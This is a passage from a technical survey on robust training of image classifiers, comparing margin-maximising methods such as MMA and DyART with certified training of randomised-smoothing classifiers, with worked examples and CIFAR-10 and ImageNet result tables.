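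The training loss penalises a correctly classified picture by the amount its estimated margin falls short of a target γ, and a misclassified picture by γ plus its estimated distance to the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues applied the same loss to hidden layers, with the layer's activations in place of the picture, which worked better than using the input alone. However, a large distance in a hidden layer implies a large input margin only if the earlier layers don't stretch small input changes into large ones.

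Differentiating the denominator during training would require second derivatives. Xu and colleagues call the method computationally prohibitive for this reason, but Elsayed and colleagues avoided the problem by treating the denominator as a constant in each update. Training then took only 20% to 60% longer than with the ordinary loss.

That shortcut can also overstate how much a training step increases the margin. In the linear example, with the denominator fixed at 5, the estimated margin is φ/5, and its gradient with respect to the two weights and the bias is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Adding a tenth of this gradient to the parameters raises φ/5 from 1 to 1.012, but raises the true margin only to 1.006. Much of the apparent gain comes from scaling up the scores, which doesn't move the boundary.

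The estimate also becomes unreliable when the network's slope changes between the picture and the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues reported better accuracy than ordinary training on all their datasets, for example 44% instead of 33% on ImageNet under a single-step attack with a perturbation size of 0.1. But their strongest test was an iterated version of that attack. Ding and colleagues judged that methods relying on such local estimates had not yet achieved strong robustness.

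### Training at the nearest boundary point

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training uses the actual input margin d(x). For correctly classified images, it aims to minimise max(0, d_max − d(x)), so an image stops contributing to the loss once its margin reaches d_max. Misclassified images contribute an ordinary classification loss.

We can't directly differentiate d(x) with respect to the weights because it is the result of a search. Ding and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the margin is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the nearest boundary point. Training can therefore increase the margin by finding that point and lowering the loss there.

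To find the nearest boundary, MMA runs PGD at some initial length and then moves along the resulting direction until the prediction changes. The network trains on the point where this happens, with a smaller weight on the clean images. Without the clean images, the loss became so flat around the data that the attack could not easily find the boundary.

In the table above, MMA keeps almost all the clean accuracy of training at 8/255 and raises accuracy at 16/255 from 12% to 19%. It is also insensitive to d_max, with clean accuracy between 84% and 89% at thresholds of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255. TRADES still did better at 8/255.

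### How fast does the boundary move?

Xu and colleagues asked whether each training step moves the boundary away from the pictures that are too close to it. They treat training as a continuous process, with weights θ(t) at time t. Let x̂(t) be the boundary point nearest to a picture x, and let R(t) be the distance between them. The speed s of the boundary relative to x is the rate of change of R, so a positive speed means the boundary is moving away from x.

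A formula for s follows from the way x̂ is defined. Since x̂ stays on the boundary, its logit margin φ(x̂, θ) is always zero. Any change in φ caused by the changing weights must therefore cancel the change caused by the movement of x̂:

∇ₓφ(x̂, θ) · x̂′ + ∇_θφ(x̂, θ) · θ′ = 0,

where the primes denote rates of change and ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Since x̂ is also the nearest such point, ∇ₓφ at x̂ points straight back towards x when we measure distance in ℓ2. If x̂ recedes from x at speed s, its movement lowers φ at the rate s‖∇ₓφ‖₂. Setting this equal to the rate at which the weights raise φ gives

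s = ∇_θφ(x̂, θ) · θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂, θ)‖₂.

The numerator is the rate at which training raises the logit margin at x̂, and the denominator converts that rate into a distance. Xu and colleagues prove the same formula for other ℓp norms, including ℓ∞, with the matching norm in the denominator. The ℓ∞ case needs a separate argument because that norm isn't differentiable everywhere.

The formula holds for any direction in which the weights might change, so it also gives the gradient of the margin:

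∇_θR = ∇_θφ(x̂, θ) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂, θ)‖_q.

For a cost h(R) that depends on the margin, one multiplies this by the derivative h′(R).

We can check the result on the linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and bias −2. The boundary point nearest to (1, 1) is (0.4, 0.2). At that point, the gradient of φ with respect to the weights and bias is (0.4, 0.2, 1), and dividing by ‖w‖₂ = 5 gives (0.08, 0.04, 0.2). Differentiating the distance formula φ(x)/‖w‖₂ gives the same result. Adding a tenth of this gradient to the parameters gives 3.008, 4.004 and −1.98, and the margin grows from 1 to 1.0048, as the formula predicts.

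Evaluating the same expression at the picture itself would give (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the flawed gradient from the fixed-denominator shortcut. The correct gradient is perpendicular to (3, 4, −2), so it doesn't reward multiplying all the parameters by a constant. This is why the method needs the nearest boundary point.

Xu and colleagues first used the speed to examine ordinary adversarial training. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One was trained normally and had 85% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. The other was adversarially trained and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% under attack. They ran a single step of adversarial training at 8/255 on each network and computed the speed for the correctly classified images in that batch. Of those images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% of them on the first network and 29.4% on the second, even though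 the step was training on these images.

Some of this conflict is probably unavoidable, because all pictures share the same weights, so moving the boundary away from one may bring it closer to another. The two percentages describe single steps. In a separate experiment that followed whole training runs, the share fell over time but never reached zero.

### The DyART loss

Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Xu and colleagues built on these results, has to find the nearest boundary point for every correctly classified image in each batch. It uses an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards the nearest point on that approximation. The attack normally needs a separate approximation for every other class, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

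They reduced the cost by replacing the highest rival score with a smooth maximum. With z_i(x) as the score of class i, the soft logit margin is

Φ(x) = z_y(x) − (1/β) log Σ_{i≠y} exp(β z_i(x)).

The smooth maximum is never below the true one and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1)/β, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and their choice of β = 5, the gap is at most 0.44. The soft boundary, where Φ = 0, is therefore at least as close to the image as the real boundary. Each search step needs only one backward pass through the network. MMA uses the same smoothing with β = 1, where the gap can reach 2.2.

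Increasing the soft margin raises a lower bound on the exact margin but doesn't necessarily increase the exact margin itself, so Xu and colleagues' claim that it will is slightly too strong. The search also remains slow. On a ResNet-18, one training step took 1,171 milliseconds with 20 search steps, compared with 531 for adversarial training and 46 for ordinary training.

The cost of a margin R is

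h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty decreases as the margin R grows. It is convex below r₀, so the same increase in margin reduces the penalty more for a picture with a small margin than for one with a larger margin. If a training step has to bring the boundary closer to some pictures, the penalty rises least when those pictures have large margins. Pictures with margins beyond r₀ have no effect on this term. The full loss is the usual cross-entropy on clean pictures plus λ times the average penalty. Training begins with ten ordinary epochs because only correctly classified pictures have a margin to increase.

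Below r₀, h favours small margins only mildly. Its slope is −exp(−αR), so exp(−αR) acts as the weight of a picture with margin R. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, so the weight falls from 1 at R = 0 to 0.83 just below r₀, where it drops to zero. The cut-off therefore matters more than the change in weight below it.

Xu and colleagues compared one step of adversarial training with one step of DyART, both from the same normally trained network and on the same batch. Adversarial training moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of the images with margins below 4/255, while DyART moved it closer to 15.3%. DyART also moved the boundary closer to a smaller share of small-margin images when the starting network was adversarially trained.

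### Accuracy under stronger attacks

A fair comparison requires strong attacks. Gowal and colleagues trained one network with MART, a variant that treats misclassified images differently, and measured 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks. The usual test is now AutoAttack, which *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes as an ensemble of four attacks.

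Xu and colleagues reported the following CIFAR-10 results in 2023, using AutoAttack and the same wide residual network, WRN-28-10, for every method.

| Method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96 | 50.14 | 16.98 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

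GAIRAT and MAIL keep the fixed radius but give more weight to images that seem close to the boundary. GAIRAT measures closeness by the number of attack steps needed to change the prediction, and MAIL by quantities such as the logit margin. Neither measure is a distance in input space, and both methods did worse in this test than unweighted adversarial training at 8/255, with GAIRAT losing 15 points.

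DyART's accuracy is 0.41 points higher than TRADES's at 8/255 but 0.80 points lower at 16/255. This reversal could arise because DyART prioritises increasing small margins. Raising an image's margin from 5/255 to 9/255 improves accuracy at 8/255 but not at 16/255, where only margins above 16/255 count. With r₀ = 16/255, DyART also stops increasing a training image's margin once it reaches 16/255. Margins tend to be smaller on new images, so many test images will fall short of that radius.

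Xu and colleagues' additional experiments support this explanation, especially the part about the cut-off. Setting α to 0 gives equal weight to every image below r₀.

| DyART setting | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 | 85.55 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| α = 0, r₀ = 16/255 | 85.10 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| α = 0, r₀ = 20/255 | 82.23 | 54.82 | 24.80 |
| α = 5, r₀ = 32/255 | 81.52 | 53.50 | 26.30 |

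With equal weights, DyART nearly matches TRADES at 16/255. Raising the cut-off to 20/255 puts DyART ahead at both radii, though its clean accuracy is slightly lower than that of TRADES. The main experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, used r₀ = 32/255, and DyART beat TRADES at both 8/255 (18.02% to 16.76%) and 16/255 (5.65% to 4.43%). TRADES was trained only at 8/255 throughout, so it too might have done better at 16/255 with a larger training radius.

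These experiments also weaken the case for the convex cost function. With α = 0, DyART follows the gradient of essentially the same objective that MMA was designed to minimise, yet it scores 54.78% at 8/255 against MMA's 44.02%. Most of the advantage over MMA must therefore come from something other than the convex cost function. One possible cause is that MMA omits the division by ‖∇ₓφ‖, which gives too much influence to images with a steep logit margin at the boundary. DyART also uses a tighter soft boundary and a search designed to find the nearest boundary point, whereas MMA searches along a single direction. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

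The lead over TRADES is also small compared with the effect of other training choices. On the same type of network, Gowal and colleagues measured 51.91% for TRADES, while Xu and colleagues measured 54.28% using a different activation function and averaging the weights over the course of training. Adding ten million generated images raised DyART's score to 63.89% at 8/255. At 16/255, DyART reached only 22.84% with the generated images, about two points more than without them.

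### Which pictures need the larger radius?

Recent papers still differ in how they treat images near the boundary. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only some training images to save computation, favouring those with the smallest logit margins. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the fixed radius of 8/255 with a separate radius for each image, based on how its confidence ranks against the others.

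Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested the assumption behind such choices. They selected correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, could make the model misclassify. Cutting the training perturbation for these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, hardly changed final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the remaining images badly damaged robustness.

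This seems at odds with DyART's aim of helping the most vulnerable pictures first, but DyART's vulnerable group is much broader and includes margins up to 4/255 or 8/255. A picture with a margin below 0.8/255 needs more than a tenfold increase to count as robust at 8/255, and many such pictures may never get that far. Together, the results suggest that training gains most from pictures at a moderate distance from the decision boundary, although neither paper tests this directly.

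Wang and colleagues used their finding in a method that reduces the perturbation for images near the boundary and adds a consistency penalty. On CIFAR-10, it reached 51.65% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 82.76% clean accuracy. The best earlier method in the comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reached 50.75% under the same attack. Both used a smaller network than the one in the DyART table, so these figures don't show that DyART is still ahead.

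### From boundary points to proofs

All these methods search for boundary points, so the distances they find are only upper bounds on the margin. Using the soft boundary doesn't solve this, because although the true soft margin is a lower bound on the input margin, the search gives only an upper bound on the soft margin. The distance it finds may therefore be larger or smaller than the input margin.

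Xu and colleagues tested whether the boundary points found by their searches were the nearest in their neighbourhood. With 100 search steps, about 85% of the exact boundary points passed. With 20 steps, barely any passed the strictest test. DyART trains with 20 steps and leaves that test out, and about 95% of its soft boundary points pass the others. Passing these tests does not rule out a closer boundary point elsewhere.

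Attacking the smoothed classifier during training makes more sense than smoothing the network only after training, because the training and the certificate then concern the same boundary. If the network is smoothed only afterward, the certificate still applies to the smoothed classifier, and a large input margin doesn't prepare the network for noise much larger than the perturbations it trained on.

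The other approach is to train on a provable lower bound on the margin, since no undiscovered boundary point can be closer than that bound. Ding and colleagues describe an early version for ReLU networks, which are linear within small regions of the input space. If the nearest boundary point lies in the same region as the image, the linear formula gives the exact margin, so training is designed to enlarge that region. When they wrote, this had worked only for small perturbations. Training can also use Lipschitz or interval bounds, which are provable too.

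Provable bounds have usually meant lower accuracy. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that certified defences did not yet match the empirical robustness of adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data had 74.50% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 (about 0.5), while the Gaussian-noise baseline for randomised smoothing had 43% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. These figures come from different classifiers, so the gap reflects both real differences in robustness and the limits of attacks and proofs.

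Measuring both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on the same network separates these effects. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both for a provable training method, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

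## How are smoothed classifiers trained to reach larger radii?

The simplified certified radius of a smoothed classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), grows with the vote share p_A, so at a fixed σ, training enlarges the radius by making the base classifier correct on more noisy copies of the input. This increases the guaranteed distance to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary without having to locate the boundary.

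Each equal increase in radius requires a much smaller increase in the share of votes than the last. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires 84.1% of the votes, a radius of 1 requires 97.7% and a radius of 1.5 requires 99.87%. For an image to have a radius of 1.5, the classifier can be wrong on only about one noisy copy in 740, so even rare mistakes limit how large the radius can be.

Ordinary training on Gaussian noise rarely samples the noisy copies that cause those mistakes. The CIFAR-10 baseline draws one noisy copy of each image per epoch, for 150 epochs. If the network misclassifies one in 740 noisy copies of an image, there is about an 82% chance that none of the 150 copies is misclassified. The methods below search for the hard copies with adversarial attacks, or change the loss so that nearly perfect vote shares still matter.

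Votes have no useful gradient, so all of these methods, like the baseline, train on the network's class probabilities instead. Let F_c(x + ε) be the probability that the network assigns to class c on a noisy copy of x, and let the soft vote share G_c(x) be its average over the noise. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, proved that the smoothing formula also holds for soft vote shares if the classifier predicts the class with the largest G_c. They used soft shares only in training and certified with ordinary votes, which consistently gave larger radii.

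### Attacking the smoothed classifier

SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. For a picture x of class y, it draws m noise vectors ε_i and searches for the attacked picture

x′ = the z with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ r that maximises −log((1/m) Σᵢ F_y(z + ε_i)).

The search uses PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training. The network then trains on m noisy copies of x′. All the copies receive the same shift, because an attacker can alter the image but can't choose the noise.

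An exact attack would find the point x′ within distance r of x where the true class has its lowest soft vote share. The share at x is at least as high, so raising the share at x′ raises a lower bound on the share at x. PGD with a handful of noise vectors only approximates this attack, but the certificate doesn't rely on it because certification counts votes on fresh noise samples afterwards.

The drawback is slow training, because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass for every noisy copy. Zhai and colleagues measured 1,990 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch with ten steps and eight copies, compared with 31 seconds for the Gaussian baseline. The full run took 83 hours instead of 1.3.

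### Training on the radius itself

MACER, short for "maximising the certified radius", does without the attack and puts the radius into the loss. Define

ξ(x) = Φ⁻¹(G_y(x)) − Φ⁻¹(max_{c≠y} G_c(x)),

so that the soft certified radius is σξ/2. The loss for one picture is

−log G_y(x) + (λσ/2) · max(0, γ − ξ(x)),

where the second term applies only if the soft smoothed classifier gets the picture right. This term is a hinge. It charges a picture λ times the amount by which its radius falls short of σγ/2, and nothing once the radius is larger.

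The two-class case shows which images the hinge acts on. Let p be the soft vote share of the true class, and let z = Φ⁻¹(p). The other class's share is 1 − p, so ξ = 2z and the radius is σz. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is √(2π) · exp(z²/2), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The network controls p only through its scores. If every noisy copy has the same p, then p rises with the logit margin at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the slopes together shows how strongly each part of the loss pushes the logit margin up. The table uses σ = 0.5 and the values Zhai and colleagues chose for that noise level, λ = 4 and γ = 8.

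| p | Radius | Slope of Φ⁻¹ | Push from cross-entropy | Push from hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | misclassified | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| 0.841 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 0.977 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 0.023 | 0.82 |
| 0.99865 | 1.5 | 226 | 0.0014 | 0.61 |
| 0.999999 | 2.4 | 202,000 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient once an image is safely classified. The hinge loss still has one, and at a radius of 1.5 it is about 450 times as large as that of cross-entropy. The hinge loss has no gradient on misclassified images.

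Zhai and colleagues introduced the hinge partly because maximising the radius directly made gradients explode, which they attributed to the slope of Φ⁻¹. The table suggests a slightly different explanation. As p approaches 1, the slope explodes but p responds less and less to the scores, and in exact arithmetic the two effects roughly cancel. But in the single-precision arithmetic common in training, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite. The hinge drops a picture at z = 4, or p = 0.99997, where the slope is only about 7,500 and p is still well short of rounding to 1.

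With γ = 8, the target radius is 4σ. This is just above 3.81σ, the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify, so the hinge loss still applies to nearly every correctly classified image. In a test at σ = 0.5, reducing γ from 8 to 2 cut certified accuracy at radius 1 from 38% to 23% but raised clean accuracy from 60% to 70%.

The best evidence for the hinge comes from removing it while keeping everything else fixed. At σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0 (no hinge) to 4 increased certified accuracy from 21% to 37% at radius 1 and from 6% to 19% at radius 1.5. Clean accuracy fell from 69% to 66%.

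MACER averages over 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10, so an epoch takes about 16 times as long as the baseline's but a quarter as long as one of ten-step SmoothAdv. Training for 440 epochs took 62 hours. With 150 epochs, it took 21 hours and reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.531 at σ = 0.25, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv.

MACER's speed advantage over SmoothAdv depends on how many attack steps SmoothAdv uses. In *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) ran SmoothAdv with two steps on a newer graphics card. Training took at most 15.5 hours, compared with 32.8 hours for MACER's 440 epochs on the same hardware.

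### The hinge at attacked points

Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas in AdvMacer, which finds x′ with the SmoothAdv attack and then applies MACER's whole loss at x′ instead of x. By the argument above, a larger radius at the worst nearby point should mean a larger radius at the picture itself. The hinge now acts only on pictures that are still classified correctly after the attack, so it leaves out correctly classified pictures that are close to the boundary.

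Computing the hinge adds almost no computation to the attack, and AdvMacer took as long to train as SmoothAdv. Liu and colleagues compared the two on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using the same attack settings. The figures are percentages.

| | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.5 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 0 |
| AdvMacer, σ = 0.5 | 58.4 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 27.0 | 0 |
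| SmoothAdv, σ = 1 | 45.8 | 37.4 | 28.8 | 23.4 | 18.0 |
| AdvMacer, σ = 1 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 18.6 |

Each of these differences is at most ten images. The gains are also mostly at small radii, which is odd for a method designed to enlarge radii.

Liu and colleagues got a larger improvement more simply, by training several networks separately and averaging their probabilities before each vote. Mistakes that the networks don't share partly cancel, which raises the vote share. At σ = 0.5, using three networks instead of one raised ACR from 0.742 to 0.772 for AdvMacer and from 0.735 to 0.777 for SmoothAdv, so AdvMacer's small lead disappeared. Certification time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

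### Agreement between noisy copies

The average probability of the true class over noisy copies doesn't show whether the classifier predicts the same class on each copy. In a two-class problem, if the true class gets a probability of 0.95 on one copy and 0.45 on another, the average is 0.7 but the votes are split. If it gets 0.7 on both copies, the average is the same but the vote is unanimous.

Consistency regularisation, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, penalises this kind of disagreement. It adds two terms to the usual loss,

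λ · KL(G(x) ‖ F(x + ε)) + η · H(G(x)),

where λ and η are weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction on one copy is from the average prediction. In the example it averages 0.23 for the split pair and 0 for the unanimous one. H is the entropy of the average prediction, and lowering it makes that prediction more confident, since copies could otherwise agree on a vague answer.

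These terms need only a few noisy copies and no attack, although Wang, Zhou and Liu write them as an addition to SmoothAdv's loss in *DRF*. Stability training, an older method, only trains the prediction on a noisy copy to match the prediction on the clean picture. At σ = 0.5 it barely improved on the Gaussian baseline, with an ACR of 0.531 against 0.525, while consistency regularisation reached 0.720.

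SmoothMix (2021) reduces overconfidence away from the data by training on mixtures of each image and an attacked version of it. It adapts mixup, which trains networks on weighted averages of inputs. Noisy copies of an image can fall in a nearby region where the classifier is overconfident in the wrong class, and their votes for that class shrink the image's certified radius. Reducing the overconfidence should therefore increase the radius. SmoothMix still needs an attack in every training step.

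### Different losses for different pictures

The methods so far mostly treat an ambiguous picture of a cat the same way as a clear one. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* that this wastes effort. Some noisy copies of a hard picture may be impossible to classify, and a network that memorises them can get worse on other pictures. Their method, CAT-RS, estimates each picture's vote share during training and uses it to choose the loss.

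CAT-RS draws four noisy copies of each picture and records the share p̂ that the network classifies correctly. It then draws a number K from the binomial distribution with four trials and success probability p̂, and trains on the K copies with the smallest cross-entropy. If the network classifies two of the four copies correctly, K is 2 on average, and training usually leaves out the hardest copies. If it classifies none correctly, CAT-RS sets K to 1 so that it still trains on the picture.

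If K is 4, CAT-RS adds a second loss. It attacks each of the four noise vectors separately within a small ball, then rescales the result so that its mean and standard deviation still match those of the original noise. The loss pulls the network's prediction on the worst of the four noisy copies towards a soft label from a smoothed classifier trained beforehand on Gaussian noise. CAT-RS shifts the noise to find rare copies that random sampling would miss, rather than shifting the picture to imitate an attacker as SmoothAdv does. Jeong and colleagues report that training takes about as much compute as SmoothAdv and SmoothMix.

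Four copies give only a rough estimate of confidence. At σ = 0.5, a picture with a true vote share of 84.1% has a radius of just 0.5, but K is 4 about 63% of the time. The second loss therefore applies to many pictures of moderate difficulty as well as the easiest ones.

DRF, short for "distributional robustness framework", changes the attack instead. SmoothAdv lets the attacker move every picture by up to r. Wang and colleagues drop this limit and charge the attacker a price τ for each unit of distance:

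minimise over the weights θ and τ ≥ 0: τr + average of max over x′ of (loss(x′) − τ‖x′ − x‖₂).

The loss can be SmoothAdv's or the one with consistency terms. The attacker moves an image only as long as the loss rises by more than τ per unit of distance, so some images move further than r and others barely move.

After each batch, training adjusts the penalty weight τ by the rule τ ← τ − ζ(r − d̄), where d̄ is the average distance moved and ζ is a step size. With r = 1, d̄ = 1.2 and ζ = 0.02, τ increases by 0.004, which discourages long moves in the next batch. So r is now a target for the average distance instead of a limit on how far each picture can move.

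The theory behind this covers every data distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the real one, meaning every distribution an attacker could produce by moving pictures less than r on average. Wang and colleagues prove that the worst expected loss over these distributions equals the penalised version above, minimised over τ. SmoothAdv is the special case in which any move beyond r has an infinite penalty.

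### Gains and losses by radius

Jeong and colleagues compared most of these methods at matched noise levels. Each column from 0 to 2.0 gives the certified accuracy at that radius, and all figures except the ACR are percentages. The ImageNet results come from 500 images.

| Setting | Training | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian noise | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0 | 0.525 |
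| | SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 | 0.684 |
| | MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 0 | 0.691 |
| | Consistency | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.720 |
| | SmoothMix | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 0 | 0.737 |
| | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 33.8 | 22.1 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 0.511 |
| | SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 0.790 |
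| | MACER | 41.4 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 23.4 | 17.4 | 0.744 |
| | Consistency | 46.3 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 0.756 |
| | SmoothMix | 45.1 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 23.4 | 17.2 | 0.773 |
| | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | Gaussian noise | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 0.875 |
| | SmoothAdv | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 1.040 |
| | Consistency | 41 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 0.982 |
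| | SmoothMix | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 1.047 |
| | CAT-RS | 44 | 38 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 1.071 |

On CIFAR-10, every method certifies more accuracy than the Gaussian noise baseline at every radius from 0.5 up, and the gap widens with the radius. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS gains 7.7 points at radius 0.5 and 18.8 at radius 1.5, where its accuracy is more than triple the baseline's. The methods lose between 0.4 and 3.9 points of clean accuracy (radius 0) at σ = 0.5, and between 0.8 and 5.7 at σ = 1. But clean accuracy can also rise. At σ = 0.25, MACER had 79.5% clean accuracy against the baseline's 76.6%, and certified 55.8% at radius 0.5 against 42.2%.

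On ImageNet, the gains start at a larger radius. No method beats the baseline at radius 0.5, and the largest gain at radius 1 is two percentage points, or ten images. The improvement is clear only at radius 2.

Better training also changes which noise level to use. With the baseline, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 have equal certified accuracy at radius 1. With CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 is better at that radius, 38.5% to 31.0%, and is still ahead at radius 1.5. σ = 1 is better only at radius 1.75, 22.0% to 20.6%, and that radius is near the largest that σ = 0.5 can certify. The penalty for a moderately large radius is therefore smaller than the baseline suggested, because reaching it no longer requires such heavy noise.

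The ranking of the methods is less certain than the decimals make it look. Each row of the table shows one choice of settings, and a different choice can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii within the same method. For SmoothAdv at σ = 0.5, Zhai and colleagues picked a released network trained with r = 2. It had only 50% clean accuracy, but it certified 38% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 1.5, where no method in the table does as well. Its ACR was 0.709, while Liu and colleagues measured 0.735 for their SmoothAdv network and the table lists 0.684.

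Results also differ between repeat runs. MACER's ACR at σ = 0.5 is 0.726 in its own paper, 0.691 in the table and 0.682 in Liu and colleagues' test. SmoothMix's ACR at σ = 1 is 0.773 in the table but 0.626 in Liu and colleagues' test. The different test images may explain some of these gaps, but probably not all.

The disagreement is largest on ImageNet. Zhai and colleagues reported an ACR of 1.008 for MACER at σ = 1, with 48% clean accuracy and 25% certified at radius 2. Liu and colleagues' MACER network reached 0.634, well below the Gaussian baseline. The newer methods' advantage over Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is large enough to hold despite these disagreements, but their ranking relative to one another may not.

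### Do the gains come from easy pictures?

The losses give reason to suspect it. MACER's hinge excludes misclassified pictures, AdvMacer's also excludes those that fail under attack, and CAT-RS applies its worst-case loss only to pictures the network classifies confidently. Certified accuracy can't fully settle the question, because it counts pictures without tracking each one across networks, but it does show at which radii the gains occur.

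The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. At σ = 1, CAT-RS raises it from 0.511 to 0.815. Up to radius 0.5, the area under both curves is about 0.20, because CAT-RS's loss in clean accuracy offsets its gain in certified accuracy by radius 0.5. About 90% of the improvement comes from radii above 1, where either method certifies fewer than a third of the images. The large rise in ACR therefore comes mostly from increasing the radius on a minority of images that the network already classifies comfortably.

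MACER shows the same shift on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At σ = 1, Zhai and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 89% and certified fewer images than the baseline at radii up to 1. At radius 2, it certified 36% of images, compared with 20% for the baseline. Its ACR was higher, although the classifier did worse on the harder digits.

Results are more mixed at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. CAT-RS cuts the share of images that are classified correctly but have a radius below 0.5 from 22.9% to 11.8%. Some of these images must have become misclassified, since clean accuracy falls by 3.4 points, but at least 7.7% of the test set moved above radius 0.5, and those images weren't easy for the baseline. The newer objectives seem to help the middle of the range under moderate noise, and they enlarge the radii of already robust images mainly under heavy noise.

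Almost none of these methods directly helps the hardest images. CAT-RS addresses them most explicitly, but it protects them by requiring less robustness on them during training. This seems to work on ImageNet, where its clean accuracy matches the baseline's while the other methods in the table lose three or four points. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy still drops at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

Results were more encouraging when Jeong and colleagues tested classifiers at σ = 0.25 on 7,500 CIFAR-10 pictures with fog, blur, compression and twelve other kinds of damage. CAT-RS classified 70.1% correctly, compared with 68.8% for MACER, 64.4% for the Gaussian baseline and 63.7% for SmoothAdv. CAT-RS and the baseline have almost the same clean accuracy at this noise level, so the gain over the baseline comes from pictures that the damage made harder to classify. These figures are accuracy at radius 0 and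 do not measure how large a radius such pictures can have.

DRF aims for a better balance by letting the attack vary between images. Wang and colleagues plotted how far the true class's log-probability exceeded the runner-up's on noisy CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1. SmoothAdv produced a long tail of very confident predictions, while consistency regularisation produced a narrow cluster of less confident ones. DRF shortened SmoothAdv's tail and spread out the cluster from consistency regularisation.

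They conclude that consistency regularisation does worse than SmoothAdv at small radii and better at large ones. Their MNIST results fit this, but the CIFAR-10 table above shows the reverse order at σ = 1. The two comparisons may well have used different versions of the method, one with the attack and one without, so the pattern probably reflects the settings more than the penalty.

DRF's effect on certified accuracy is small, at least on MNIST. Added to SmoothAdv at σ = 1, it changed clean accuracy from 95.7% to 95.6% and raised certified accuracy from 43.2% to 44.1% at radius 2 and from 22.2% to 24.2% at radius 2.5. At radius 1 it made almost no difference. A higher starting value of τ gave better clean accuracy but smaller radii, so τ still depends partly on a manual choice. Although DRF was meant to spread robustness more evenly, its gains on MNIST are again largest at the radii that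 only the easiest digits reach.

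## How do Lipschitz-bounded networks turn a trained margin into a guarantee?

A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. One forward pass gives the logit margin, and dividing this margin by the limit gives a certified radius, with no sampling and no failure probability. Randomised smoothing treats the base classifier as a black box, so it needs thousands of votes on noisy copies to certify one image. Smoothing also limits a rate of change, but that of Φ⁻¹ of the vote shares instead of the network's own scores.

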